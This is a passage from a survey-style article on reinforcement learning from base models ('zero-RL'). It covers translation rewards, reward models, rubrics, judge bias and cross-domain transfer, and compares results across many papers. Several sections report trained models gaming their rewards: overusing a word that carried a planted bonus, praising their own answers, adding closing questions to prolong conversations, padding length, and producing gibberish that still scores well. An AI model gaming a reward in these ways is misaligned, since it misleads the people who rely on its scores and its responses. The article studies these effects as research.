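Reasoning may contribute little to these gains. Feng and colleagues trained another model to translate directly, and it scored 69.6 on COMETKiwi for English to Chinese, compared with 69.4 for the model that reasoned first and 67.3 for supervised fine-tuning. However, the paper describes both reinforcement learning runs as using COMETKiwi alone, but the reasoning model's scores are identical to those of the model trained on both metrics. If the direct model was trained on COMETKiwi alone, it should be compared with the reasoning model that scored 72.1,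 and that comparison suggests reasoning did help.

The starting model mattered here too. Llama and Tower, a family of models built for translation, learned the format more slowly than Qwen and often filled the reasoning section with placeholder text. The format reward checks only for the tags, so it did not penalize this.

*From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) extends text comparison to open-ended writing. A language model extracts points of content and style from each reference response before training, and simple rules then check new responses for them. These checks allow more varied wording than BLEU, but a response can't earn credit for a good point that the reference leaves out.

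### The reference still has to be right

Apart from COMETKiwi, every reward in these experiments treats the reference as correct. If the reference is wrong, a model that reasons well gives it a low probability and gets a low reward, while a model that happens to make the same mistake gets the highest reward. VeriFree's second part then trains the model to repeat the wrong answer, though with little weight when the reasoning leads to a different one. A log-probability method with a fixed weight trains on the wrong answer just as strongly whatever the reasoning.

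Much of the answer checking therefore moves from training to data preparation. VeriFree and RLPR both used General-Reasoner's questions, which Gemini had already selected, and both filtered them again with another large model. The experiments don't show how well either method would work with unfiltered reference answers.

Reference translations can also be unreliable. *SSR-Zero* (2025) points out that collections of translated text contain errors, machine translations and unnatural phrasing. It drops the references and has the model score its own translations. This removes bad references but also the outside check on the model's judgments. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite theoretical work finding that self-rewarding can sharpen knowledge a model already has but can't add new knowledge.

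## Open-ended tasks with preference models and rubrics as reward

Many different responses to a request for an email, a meal plan or a short story can be good, so comparing a response with one reference text is a poor test. Developers instead use a reward model to score each response. Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero because they had seen reward scores rise while performance fell. Several groups have since used them to train base models, with mixed results.

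### How a preference becomes a reward

To build a reward model, developers collect pairs of responses to the same request and have people, or sometimes other models, choose the better one. They then train a network to give each response a score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If a preference model scores response A 1 point higher than response B, people should choose A about 73% of the time, and if the gap is 2 points, about 88%. Only the differences between scores matter, which suits GRPO because it compares responses to the same request. These scores also ease the zero-reward problem, because eight poor responses from a base model will almost never get identical scores.

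But GRPO can amplify a slight bias. Suppose people chose the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to score longer responses about 0.4 points higher. If a base model writes eight equally good responses, four long and four short, GRPO divides by the small standard deviation and gives the long ones an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1. A group with four right and four wrong answers would get the same advantages. Real differences in quality usually dilute this effect, but it accumulates because every request adds the same push towards length.

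The model being trained never sees an example response, but it still receives a lot of human supervision because each score from the reward model reflects many human choices.

If the model reasons before it responds, the reward model normally receives only the response, so the reasoning affects the reward only by making the response better or worse.

### RLMT: planning before responding

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, call this arrangement reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking, or RLMT. Two of their Princeton runs, from the Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B base models, meet the strict definition of zero-RL. They used a fixed prompt to instruct each model to plan inside one pair of tags and respond inside another. The 7,560 training requests came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2,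 an open reward model, scored the responses. They trained with GRPO for 120 steps, using groups of 8, a KL weight of 0.001 and a limit of 4,096 tokens per response.

For each run, the team trained a matching model that responded without a plan. The table covers three chat benchmarks, all scored by language models. WildBench compares each response with one from GPT-4 on a scale from −100 to 100. AlpacaEval 2 gives the percentage of wins against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for length, and Arena-Hard v2 scores range from 0 to 100. The last column also includes tests of creative writing, factual recall, instruction following and general knowledge.

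| Model | WildBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | Chat average | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base | −87.6 | 1.7 | 0.8 | −28.4 | 3.4 |
| The same, trained without thinking | −4.8 | 29.8 | 4.5 | 9.8 | 25.4 |
| The same, trained with thinking | 7.2 | 34.0 | 5.6 | 15.6 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −7.0 | 32.1 | 5.1 | 10.1 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | −65.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 | −19.8 | 11.9 |
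| The same, trained without thinking | 13.4 | 48.4 | 8.8 | 23.5 | 33.5 |
| The same, trained with thinking | 22.2 | 54.0 | 10.8 | 29.0 | 36.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.2 | 37.1 | 10.0 | 23.1 | 35.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the reward model rather than from thinking. Training without thinking raised the chat average by 38 points for Llama and 43 for Qwen, while thinking added about 6 more for Llama and 5.5 for Qwen. WildBench has extra weight in these averages because its scale is twice as wide as the others. If it were rescaled to 0 to 100, thinking would add about 4 points for each model.

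The thinking Llama model beat Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 5.5 points on chat, although Meta had trained the Instruct model on more than 25 million examples. Averaged over all seven tests, the thinking model trailed by 2.1 points, mainly because it scored 56.2 on general knowledge and the Instruct model scored 70.0. The thinking Qwen model beat its instruction-tuned counterpart on both averages, but nearly all of its lead on chat came from AlpacaEval 2, and the two models tied on WildBench.

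The choice of algorithm strongly affected the results. With PPO instead of GRPO, the thinking Llama model reached a chat average of 13.4, but Qwen finished at −19.4, barely above its starting score.

A supervised warm-up also helped, though it helped Llama much more than Qwen. Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned both base models on about 6,000 responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with a written plan, and then ran the same reinforcement learning. Llama's chat average rose from 15.6 to 35.4 and Qwen's from 29.0 to 34.7. A reward model can rank a base model's stories, but this does little good if none of them are good. With the warm-up, Llama's creative writing score rose from 49.0 to 80.9.

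### What the reward model gets wrong

The team's other tests used warmed-up models, so they are less direct evidence about zero-RL. In one test, having the reward model score the plan as well as the response lowered the average over seven benchmarks from 42.1 to 36.4. The reward model had been trained on finished responses, and its scores for plans were apparently unreliable.

Replacing the reward model with ArmoRM, which the team considered weaker, cut the Llama model's chat average from 35.4 to 14.8. Using a newer Skywork model instead raised the average to 39.0 but lowered the general knowledge score from 61.7 to 47.7, so a reward model that is better for chat may worsen performance on other tasks.

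The models also got worse at following precise instructions. On IFEval, which tests whether responses obey rules such as "do not use commas", the thinking Llama model scored 56.0 after its warm-up and 36.4 after reinforcement learning. The model without thinking fell from 50.5 to 36.8. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute the drop to the reward model, which has trouble judging whether a response obeys such rules, even though a few lines of code could check for commas perfectly.

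To test how quickly a model finds a loophole, they added a bonus of half a standard deviation to the score of any response containing the word "absolutely". At step 70, the thinking model used the word in 96% of its rollouts and the other model in 19%. By step 100, both were above 94%. Thinking seems to have helped the model find the exploit sooner, although this was a single pair of runs.

Similar habits appeared without any planted bonus. After reinforcement learning, the thinking model praised its own response ("Here is a comprehensive response") about 22 percentage points more often, and the model without thinking did so 11 points more often. Closing questions designed to prolong the conversation became 23 and 18 points more common, respectively. The model without thinking also added more bullet points. Both models wrote about 170 more words per response, so thinking did not make the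 length bias worse.

### Mixing open-ended and checkable tasks

*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) trained base models on open-ended requests and problems with known answers at the same time. The runs started from Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, so they are also strict zero-RL. Only about a tenth of the prompts were open-ended: 36,125 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The rest were 178,535 mathematics problems and 125,798 questions from General-Reasoner.

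A verifier gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. For open-ended requests, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-72B scored responses from −5 to 5. Correct formatting added 0.5. Training used GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty, and lasted up to about 700 steps. The team gradually raised the length limit from 2,048 to 24,576 tokens.

The table compares the results with Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions of the same models. Scores are percentages except on WritingBench, which has a ten-point scale.

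| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Instruct, without thinking mode | 29.1 | 39.3 | 79.6 | 54.6 | 7.2 |
| Zero-RL from the 8B base | 46.0 | 53.0 | 86.2 | 61.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct, without thinking mode | 31.7 | 54.8 | 86.3 | 63.6 | 7.2 |
| Zero-RL from the 14B base | 59.7 | 58.0 | 89.3 | 65.0 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the instruction-tuned models favours the zero-RL models, because only the zero-RL models reasoned at length. Zeng and colleagues left out the thinking mode because Alibaba had trained it on the reasoning of much larger models.

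Their ablation is more informative. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 450 steps with and without the open-ended requests. Including them raised the score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 71.5 to 84.8. Scores on MATH 500, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which have checkable answers, changed by at most one point.

### The length penalty

In early runs, the answers to open-ended requests kept getting longer while the reasoning before them stayed short. The team concluded that the model was exploiting the reward model's preference for long answers, and added two penalties. One applies when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning, and the other when the answer exceeds 1,024 tokens. Each has a limit of about −1, and the trainer doubles their sum.

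Take a response with 720 tokens of reasoning and a 2,000-token answer. The answer is 1,280 tokens longer than the reasoning, so

penalty for the difference = (512 − 1,280) / 1,536 = −0.5

penalty for the answer = −0.00025 × 2,000 = −0.5

total = 2 × (−0.5 − 0.5) = −2

Two points are a fifth of the reward model's range, enough to cancel a large advantage in quality. The model can recover one of them by writing a shorter answer or by padding its reasoning to 1,488 tokens, which removes the penalty for the difference. The formula doesn't account for whether the additional 768 tokens are useful. The penalty also jumps by about half a point when an answer grows from 1,024 to 1,025 tokens, although Zeng and colleagues describe it as smooth.

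Both the reasoning and the answers grew longer with the penalty, while only the answers did without it. The team takes this as evidence that the penalty encourages reasoning on general tasks. The comparison shows that the penalty changed the lengths as intended, but the team reports no benchmark scores for the run without it, so the effect on quality is unknown.

One published example also suggests that some reward hacking survived. The user asked only for an email requesting permission to replace a departing employee, but the trained model introduced its draft as "polished and professional" and followed it with a section headed "Why This Works".

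### Chat prompts and no written plan

*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, University of California, Riverside, 2026) reports a third set of strict zero-RL runs, which varied the training prompts and the reward separately. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, using PPO for 60 iterations with no KL penalty and a limit of 3,072 tokens. The reward came from a second-generation Skywork model with 8 billion parameters. The trained models did not write a separate thinking section.

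The table shows scores on AlpacaEval 2 and the original version of Arena-Hard, which is easier than the one in the RLMT tests. The last column gives the median length in tokens of the AlpacaEval responses. The two models trained with verifiers had medians of 434 and 440.

| Training prompts | Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 4.3 | 26.5 | 668 |
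| Mathematics | Rules | 29.9 | 64.2 | 434–440 |
| Many subjects | General-Verifier | 35.1 | 65.9 | 434–440 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 34.3 | 65.8 | 400 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 47.8 | 73.7 | 528 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 54.0 | 76.6 | 665 |
| Chat | Reward model | 61.2 | 79.4 | 729 |

Replacing the rules with the reward model made little difference on mathematics prompts, perhaps because solutions to such problems differ in few ways that people care about apart from being right. On prompts from many subjects it added nearly 13 points on AlpacaEval 2. The more open-ended the prompts, the more the reward model helped. (The model trained on chat alone also improved at mathematics, a matter of transfer between domains.)

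Length bias does not seem to fully explain why scores and lengths rise together in the last four rows. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts for length, and the original Arena-Hard has an optional correction for length and formatting. That correction lowers the chat model's score only from 79.4 to 77.0, still far above the 62.8 of the model trained with rules. The mathematics model in the fourth row also scored far higher than the base model while writing much shorter responses.

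Part of the early gain probably came from the model learning to end its responses. The base model reached the 4,096-token limit on a quarter of the Arena-Hard requests, compared with 1.4% for the chat-trained model. This can't explain the differences between the trained models, because they all rarely reached the limit.

The AlpacaEval score rose with the number of chat prompts used in training, from 34.8 with about 1,000 prompts to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000. Training also lengthened from 15 to 60 iterations as the sets grew, so the gains could come from either the extra prompts or the extra training. The recipe also worked on Qwen3-8B-Base, where training on chat prompts raised the Arena-Hard score from 45.6 to 85.1.

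### Why chat prompts alone worked for some teams

Zeng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B-Base on open-ended requests alone. After about 50 steps, its reasoning and answers suddenly became much longer without gaining substance, and the team stopped the run near step 150. In one example from this run, the reasoning contained nothing useful. However, the Princeton and Riverside teams got large improvements from training only on open-ended requests.

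| | Princeton (RLMT) | Riverside | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| Requests | WildChat | UltraFeedback | ShareGPT |
| Reward model | Skywork, 8B | Skywork V2, 8B | Tencent's own, 72B |
| Written reasoning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rollouts | About 61,000 | About 61,000 | About 100,000 when lengths jumped |
| Limit on response length | 4,096 tokens | 3,072 tokens | Up to 24,576 tokens in the main runs |
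| Measure of success | Benchmarks | Benchmarks | Lengths and examples |

Training length is one possible explanation. If Tencent's batch size of 128 refers to prompts, the sudden growth began after about 100,000 rollouts, more than either of the other teams ran, so they might have met the same problem had they continued. Measured in updates, however, the Riverside team trained for longer, with four updates per iteration and 240 in all, than Tencent had when the growth began, after only about 50.

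The limits on length may matter more. A response that runs past 3,072 or 4,096 tokens is cut off, and a reward model will usually score it badly, so a low limit works as a length penalty. Tencent's limit was eventually much higher. Its explicit length penalty was apparently switched on in the failed run, but that penalty stops growing once the answer passes 4,096 tokens. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and a 10,000-token answer loses only 2 points, the same as one that writes twice as much. If the reward model gives more than 2 extra points for a very long answer, writing one still raises the total reward.

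The reward models also differ, and the ArmoRM experiment showed how much this choice affects results. A larger reward model is not necessarily harder to exploit, and researchers outside Tencent can't easily test the one it used. The requests seem a less likely cause, since WildChat and ShareGPT both contain ordinary chatbot conversations. In the RLMT experiments, switching the warmed-up Llama model to UltraFeedback requests lowered its chat average by only 3 points. The KL penalty can't fully explain the difference either, because the Riverside runs had none.

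The teams also judged success differently. In Bhaskar and colleagues' strict zero-RL run from Llama, reasoning and responses grew longer during training, which they describe as learning to think longer. Tencent's team saw length grow faster and called it reward hacking, because it had looked for step-by-step analysis and self-correction. The Riverside models had no reasoning section to check for these. Tencent's team did not publish benchmark scores for its failed run. Its model may have written better responses at step 50 than the base model did, even though its reasoning was empty.

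Scoring the failed run's checkpoints on a length-adjusted benchmark would settle that point. To find the cause of the sudden growth, one could repeat the run with a Skywork reward model, and again with a 4,096-token limit.

### Writing-Zero: judging responses in pairs

A score for a single response has no natural upper limit, so a model that finds an exploit can keep raising its reward. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) used comparisons between two responses instead. They trained Qwen3-32B-Base to write, mostly in Chinese, without fine-tuning it first.

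Their judge was a second copy of the same base model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 critiques by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that agreed with human choices, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for picking the response people had preferred. The finished judge reads two responses, writes criteria suited to the request, critiques both responses and scores each from 0 to 10. Training also had to correct position bias. Claude had favoured the response it read first about 60% of the time, while the fine-tuned judge initially favoured the second.

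During the training of the writer, a step works as follows:

1. The model writes 16 responses to a request.
2. The trainer picks one of them at random as a temporary reference.
3. The judge compares the responses with it. Each one that beats the reference gets an advantage of +1, and the rest get −1.
4. If the average advantage is above 0.6 or below −0.6, the trainer drops the request.

If 5 of 16 responses beat the reference, the average reward is (5 − 11)/16, or −0.375, and the request is kept. If the reference is excellent and only 2 responses beat it, the average is −0.75 and the request is dropped. No response can earn more than +1, however highly the judge rates it.

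For comparison, the team trained the same base model using GRPO and an ordinary reward model. The table shows scores on the public WritingBench and on 211 requests from the team's own test set. Another reward model, trained on human preferences about responses to that test set, scored the responses to the 211 requests. The last two columns give the average length of the whole response and of the part that explains or praises the response.

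| Model | WritingBench | Own test set | Response length | Explanation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B base | 6.89 | 1.23 | – | – |
| Trained with an ordinary reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 | 1,872 | 417 |
| Writing-Zero | 8.29 | 3.84 | 1,292 | 58 |
| Fine-tuned on in-house examples | 8.56 | 3.31 | 1,251 | 125 |
| Qwen3-32B-Instruct | 8.64 | 3.32 | – | – |

Training with the ordinary reward model led to severe reward hacking. More than a fifth of the average response was self-justification, and Jia and colleagues report that the responses degenerated into mostly unreadable gibberish. Yet the model trained this way got the highest WritingBench score in their comparison, above DeepSeek-R1's 8.55. A high WritingBench score therefore deserves little weight by itself, including in Tencent's results, where WritingBench was one of the four open-ended benchmarks.

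On held-out creative writing comparisons, the pairwise judge agreed with human choices 57.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the ordinary reward model and 50% for guessing. Yet the model trained with the pairwise judge wrote better. The reward's limit of +1 may have helped by capping how much a consistent bias in the judge could add. But the two runs differed in both the judge and the algorithm, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. As with learned verifiers, a judge's accuracy on a fixed test does not show how well it will hold up as a reward during training.

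### Rubrics

A rubric breaks quality into criteria that a judge can assess separately. For the email about the departing employee, a rubric might give 3 points for asking leadership to approve the replacement, 2 for saying when the employee leaves, 2 for explaining why the former intern is suitable and 1 for a professional tone. A response that meets every criterion except the departure date earns 6 of 8 points, or 0.75. The scores for each criterion make the reward easier to inspect than a single number from a reward model. But the judge deducts nothing for a "Why This Works" section unless a criterion forbids it.

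*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* describes one way to combine rubrics with exact checks. In that 2026 paper, GPT-5 writes a rubric for each request, a second model turns explicit constraints into checking programs, and a third applies the rubric and gives an overall score. Training on 13,000 prompts improved Qwen3-4B on all five benchmarks reported:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
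|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83.4 | 86.5 |
| IFBench | 29.4 | 35.9 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 14.7 | 22.0 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 59.4 | 79.8 |
| WritingBench | 70.0 | 76.4 |

The warmed-up Llama models lost 14 to 20 points on IFEval when a reward model alone scored their outputs. The checking programs probably account for much of the difference, though the models and data also differ. Qwen3-4B had already been through instruction tuning and reasoning training, so this is not zero-RL.

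*MatrixReward* (2026) likewise starts from Qwen3-8B, apparently not the base version. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads a request and four existing responses to it, then writes three to five weighted criteria, so the rubric partly depends on what those responses contain.

Rubrics have not clearly beaten reward models. Bhaskar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward model and compared the result with another team's model, trained from the same starting point with checklists as the reward. Their model averaged 48.3 on chat and creative writing, while the checklist model averaged 32.1. The teams also used different training methods and data, so the checklists may not explain the gap. No rubric experiment covered here started from a base model, whose first responses might meet so few criteria that in most groups every response would score zero.

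### Judges with the same tastes

Nearly every score for open-ended tasks comes from another language model. If that judge shares the reward model's biases, training can raise the score without producing responses that people would prefer. This problem is most obvious in *MatrixReward*, where Qwen3.6-35B-A3B supplies the training reward and also judges all four benchmarks. A model that learned to exploit this judge would receive both higher rewards and higher benchmark scores.

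Using a different judge helps, but the two judges may share biases. Both may have learned from text and human ratings that favour long, confident and neatly formatted responses. Adjusting for length and formatting removes only biases that someone has thought to measure, and does not correct for self-praise.

Yin and colleagues rescored some of their models with a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The chat-trained model's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval was 61.2% with the original judge, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, but 21.9% with Gemini. The model trained on mathematics with rule-based rewards scored 29.9% and 8.9%. Both judges ranked the chat-trained model above the mathematics-trained one, so that advantage is fairly solid, but whether it writes better than GPT-4 Turbo depends on the judge. The chat-trained model still did well when the team used smaller reward models.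 However, all the reward models came from the Skywork family and were trained on the same preference data, so this test could not reveal a bias they shared.

Human ratings are scarce. Bhaskar and colleagues had people rank responses to 50 WildBench requests without knowing which model wrote them. The Llama model with thinking beat the one without it on 31 of the 50 requests (62%). If the two were equally good, one or the other would win at least 31 times in about 12% of such comparisons. Jia and colleagues had people compare responses to 166 requests. Their pairwise method clearly improved on the fine-tuned model it started from, with 47 wins, 13 losses and the rest ties. Against the same fine-tuned model trained with an ordinary reward model, it won 28 and lost 18, a difference that could easily be chance.

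Both human tests used models that had been through supervised fine-tuning. For the strict zero-RL models, including Writing-Zero, the published evidence of better chat and writing comes from scores given by other models.

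## Whether reasoning learned in one domain carries to others

If training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, also improved a model's chat and writing, developers would have less need for reward models and rubrics on tasks that no program can mark. If the benefits don't carry over, each domain needs its own training questions and reward.

### What a gain in another domain can mean

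When a model improves at mathematics after training on puzzles, as in *Logic-RL*, it may have learned a skill that both tasks use, or it may only have learned to write longer responses and state its answers clearly. Training might also have made it more likely to use what it learned in pretraining, whether general knowledge of mathematics or the answers to the test questions.

Several controls help to separate these explanations:

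| Control | What it shows |
|---|---|
| A run that rewards only the format | How much of the gain comes from readable answers |
| A comparison at equal response lengths | How much comes from writing more |
| A run with random rewards | Whether the gain depends on rewarding right answers |
| Test questions newer than the model | Whether the model is recalling answers |
| A starting model from another family | Whether the gain depends on one developer's pretraining data |

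A gain that remains after all of these checks is good evidence of a shared skill, though general familiarity with the subject could still contribute to the gain, even on new questions.

An easier control is to choose a test on which the starting model already formats its answers correctly. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes training a Qwen3-4B model to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its accuracy on MATH 500 rose from 13% to 65%, but the untrained model scored low partly because of how it formatted its answers. On GSM8K, where format was not a problem, accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, and this smaller gain is a better estimate of what carried over. The training included an imitation stage, but imitation alone left the GSM8K score at 82%.

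Yin and colleagues sorted the errors that a Qwen3-4B base model made on MATH 500 before and after they trained it on chat requests with a reward model. Its accuracy rose by 7.6 points, of which 6.6 came from fewer reasoning errors and 1.0 from fewer badly formatted answers. Better formatting is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain, but recall could, because a remembered answer would also count as one fewer reasoning error.

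### Training on several domains, separately and together

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, ran strict zero-RL on the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base models. They used 3,000 problems each from mathematics, code, science, logic, tables and simulation, in which the model predicts a program's input or output without running it.

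Scores in mathematics, code and science improved after training on almost any other domain, but scores in logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model trained on them directly. Even in mathematics and code, training on other domains raised scores on the easier tests much more than on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, a set of harder programming problems.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen was pretrained on a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so training on anything can bring that knowledge out. They can't check this directly because Alibaba has not released the data. They also continued each run until its accuracy stopped rising, to make sure the model had learned to follow instructions. This makes the runs easier to compare, but the gains over the base model still include any improvement from learning the format.

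A model trained on all six domains at once did about as well in each as the model trained on that domain alone, and sometimes better. The combined model was trained on 18,000 problems and each single-domain model on 3,000, so the result shows that the domains did not interfere much with one another, but it doesn't show that mixing them is more efficient.

The team then trained on its full set of 92,000 problems and compared the resulting 7-billion-parameter model with three earlier zero-RL models that other groups had trained on mathematics or academic subjects. On zebra puzzles, it scored 39.4%, while the others scored between 0.1% and 1.0%. The scoring gives partial credit, so even poor guesses should earn more than 1%. The other models probably did not write their answers in the required form, so their low scores may not mean that their reasoning failed to transfer.

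The choice of training questions within a domain also affects how well the training carries over to other domains. When Cheng and colleagues removed the easier mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

Longer responses can't explain all the gains. When models were trained on code, logic or tables alone, their responses became shorter as rewards rose, yet this training could still improve performance in other domains.

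Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, found much the same pattern when they trained the Qwen3-4B base model with GRPO on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time. The table shows accuracy in per cent at the first and last training steps.

| Trained on | MATH 500 | GPQA | Knights and knaves | Enigmata puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
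| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Knights and knaves | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
| Enigmata puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

Training on knights and knaves puzzles improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did, but the starting scores suggest that much of this gain came from learning the answer format. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and a model that scores 10% often fails to give a usable answer. After training on either mathematics or knights and knaves, the model still scored below 25% on GPQA.

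Yin and colleagues' tests of the same base model support this reading. The model scored 71.6% on MATH 500 before any training, higher than any of the final scores in the table. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, it scored 43.4% both before and after training on mathematics. The nine-point gain in science that Yang and colleagues found after mathematics training therefore disappears when the base model can already give a usable answer.

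The order of training mattered too. In a separate evaluation, training on mathematics and then science gave 83.3% on MATH 500 and 40.8% on GPQA. The reverse order gave 77.8% and 25.4%, so training on mathematics had undone most of what the model had learned from science. Training on mathematics, science and knights-and-knaves puzzles together avoided this, and the model scored 80.4% on MATH 500, 40.0% on GPQA and 95.4% on the puzzles.

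### Training on mathematics alone

Developers have far more checkable problems in mathematics than in most subjects, so they would benefit most if training on mathematics were enough to improve reasoning in other subjects. *Nemotron-CrossThink* (Akter, Prabhumoye et al., 2025) compared mathematics problems with questions from general academic subjects by training the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO on different mixtures. The reward was rule-based and required a correct answer in the right format. The averages below, in per cent, cover five general tests, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, and two mathematics tests.

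| Training questions | General tests | Mathematics tests | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 44.2 | 44.8 |
| General subjects only | 49.2 | 63.6 | 53.3 |
| Mathematics only | 51.2 | 74.3 | 57.8 |
| Two parts general, one part mathematics | 52.8 | 71.3 | 58.1 |

Training on mathematics alone gave better results than training on general questions, even on the general tests. Strict marking seems to explain most of this. Most of the general questions were multiple choice, and the marking rule required the model to reproduce the full text of the chosen option. When Akter and colleagues asked for only the option letter, the model trained on general questions improved from 49.2% to almost 51% on the general tests, nearly level with the model trained on mathematics.

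The best mixture beats mathematics alone by a reported 1.61 points on the general tests, but by 0.3 points over all seven tests. Shorter responses are a stronger argument for the mixture. Its correct responses used 28% fewer tokens, because the model learned to answer general questions briefly while still writing out its mathematics. The model trained on mathematics alone wrote longer responses but did no better on general subjects.

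The effect also depends on which mathematics problems are used. In shorter runs on single datasets, training on NuminaMath raised the MMLU-Pro score from 45.0% to 52.1%, while training on MATH lowered it to 31.6%. Training on MATH also lowered the GPQA Diamond score from 31.8% to 21.7%, which is worse than random guessing. The model may have stopped choosing from the given options because the MATH problems had none.

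Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, asked whether the training method affects transfer. They trained the Qwen3-14B base model on one set of mathematics problems in two ways. One model imitated correct solutions by Qwen3-32B in its thinking mode, and the other used GRPO with a reward for right answers. Both became good at mathematics, with 52.0% and 55.7% on AIME 2024, up from 13.0%. Outside mathematics, they differed widely:

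| Test | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA, medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA, questions in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO, common sense | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
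| HaluEval, factual errors | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning lowered none of the eight scores, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered six, though one score of 2.3% seems to reflect unreadable answers more than lost knowledge. These results are useful evidence for zero-RL over imitation of a stronger model, but weaker evidence that training on mathematics improves general reasoning. The largest gain, on ACPBench, almost certainly comes partly from better answer formatting, because the base model scored so low and both methods raised its score by more than 50 points. The gains on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench are more convincing.

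The team's transferability index hides this problem. It divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. The ACPBench score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of 511% that dominates the average. The reinforcement learning model's index for other reasoning tasks is 80, but would be about 15 without ACPBench. A model fine-tuned to imitate solutions without long reasoning has an index of 742, mainly because it improved so little in mathematics.

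Huan and colleagues also audited more than 20 published models and found that those trained by reinforcement learning usually transferred better. They think this is because reinforcement learning changes the model less, and it did change token probabilities less than fine-tuning did. But on the last four tests in the table, their measure of internal change was almost the same for the two models (36.9 and 38.2), while the average scores differed widely (53.2% and 21.1%).

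Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, are more pessimistic. They compared 18 published models with the models they were trained from, most of which could already follow instructions. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points in the domains used for training and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. The changes elsewhere ranged from −27.9 to +24.3 points, so the average is a poor guide to how any one model will do.

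Their controlled experiment is more useful. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code or knowledge-heavy subjects such as law and medicine. This is not zero-RL, but the model could already reason and format its answers, so it had less to gain from learning a format. Training on mathematics helped with code, and training on the knowledge questions helped with mathematics. Neither mathematics nor code helped with the knowledge tests. Training on the knowledge questions lowered scores on those tests too, so in this case a reward from the same domain was not enough to improve them either.

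Hu and colleagues' figures suggest that the choice of starting model makes a difference, although the paper concludes that it does not. After training on mathematics, the DeepSeek model lost 1.8 points outside mathematics, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.4, a small but statistically significant improvement.

### Between checkable tasks and chat

Unlike these experiments, Yin and colleagues' runs on mathematics and chat compare checkable tasks with open-ended ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the AIME column averages the 2024, 2025 and 2026 exams.

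| Training | MATH 500 | AIME | HumanEval | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 43.4 |
| Mathematics, rules | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 43.4 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 49.0 |

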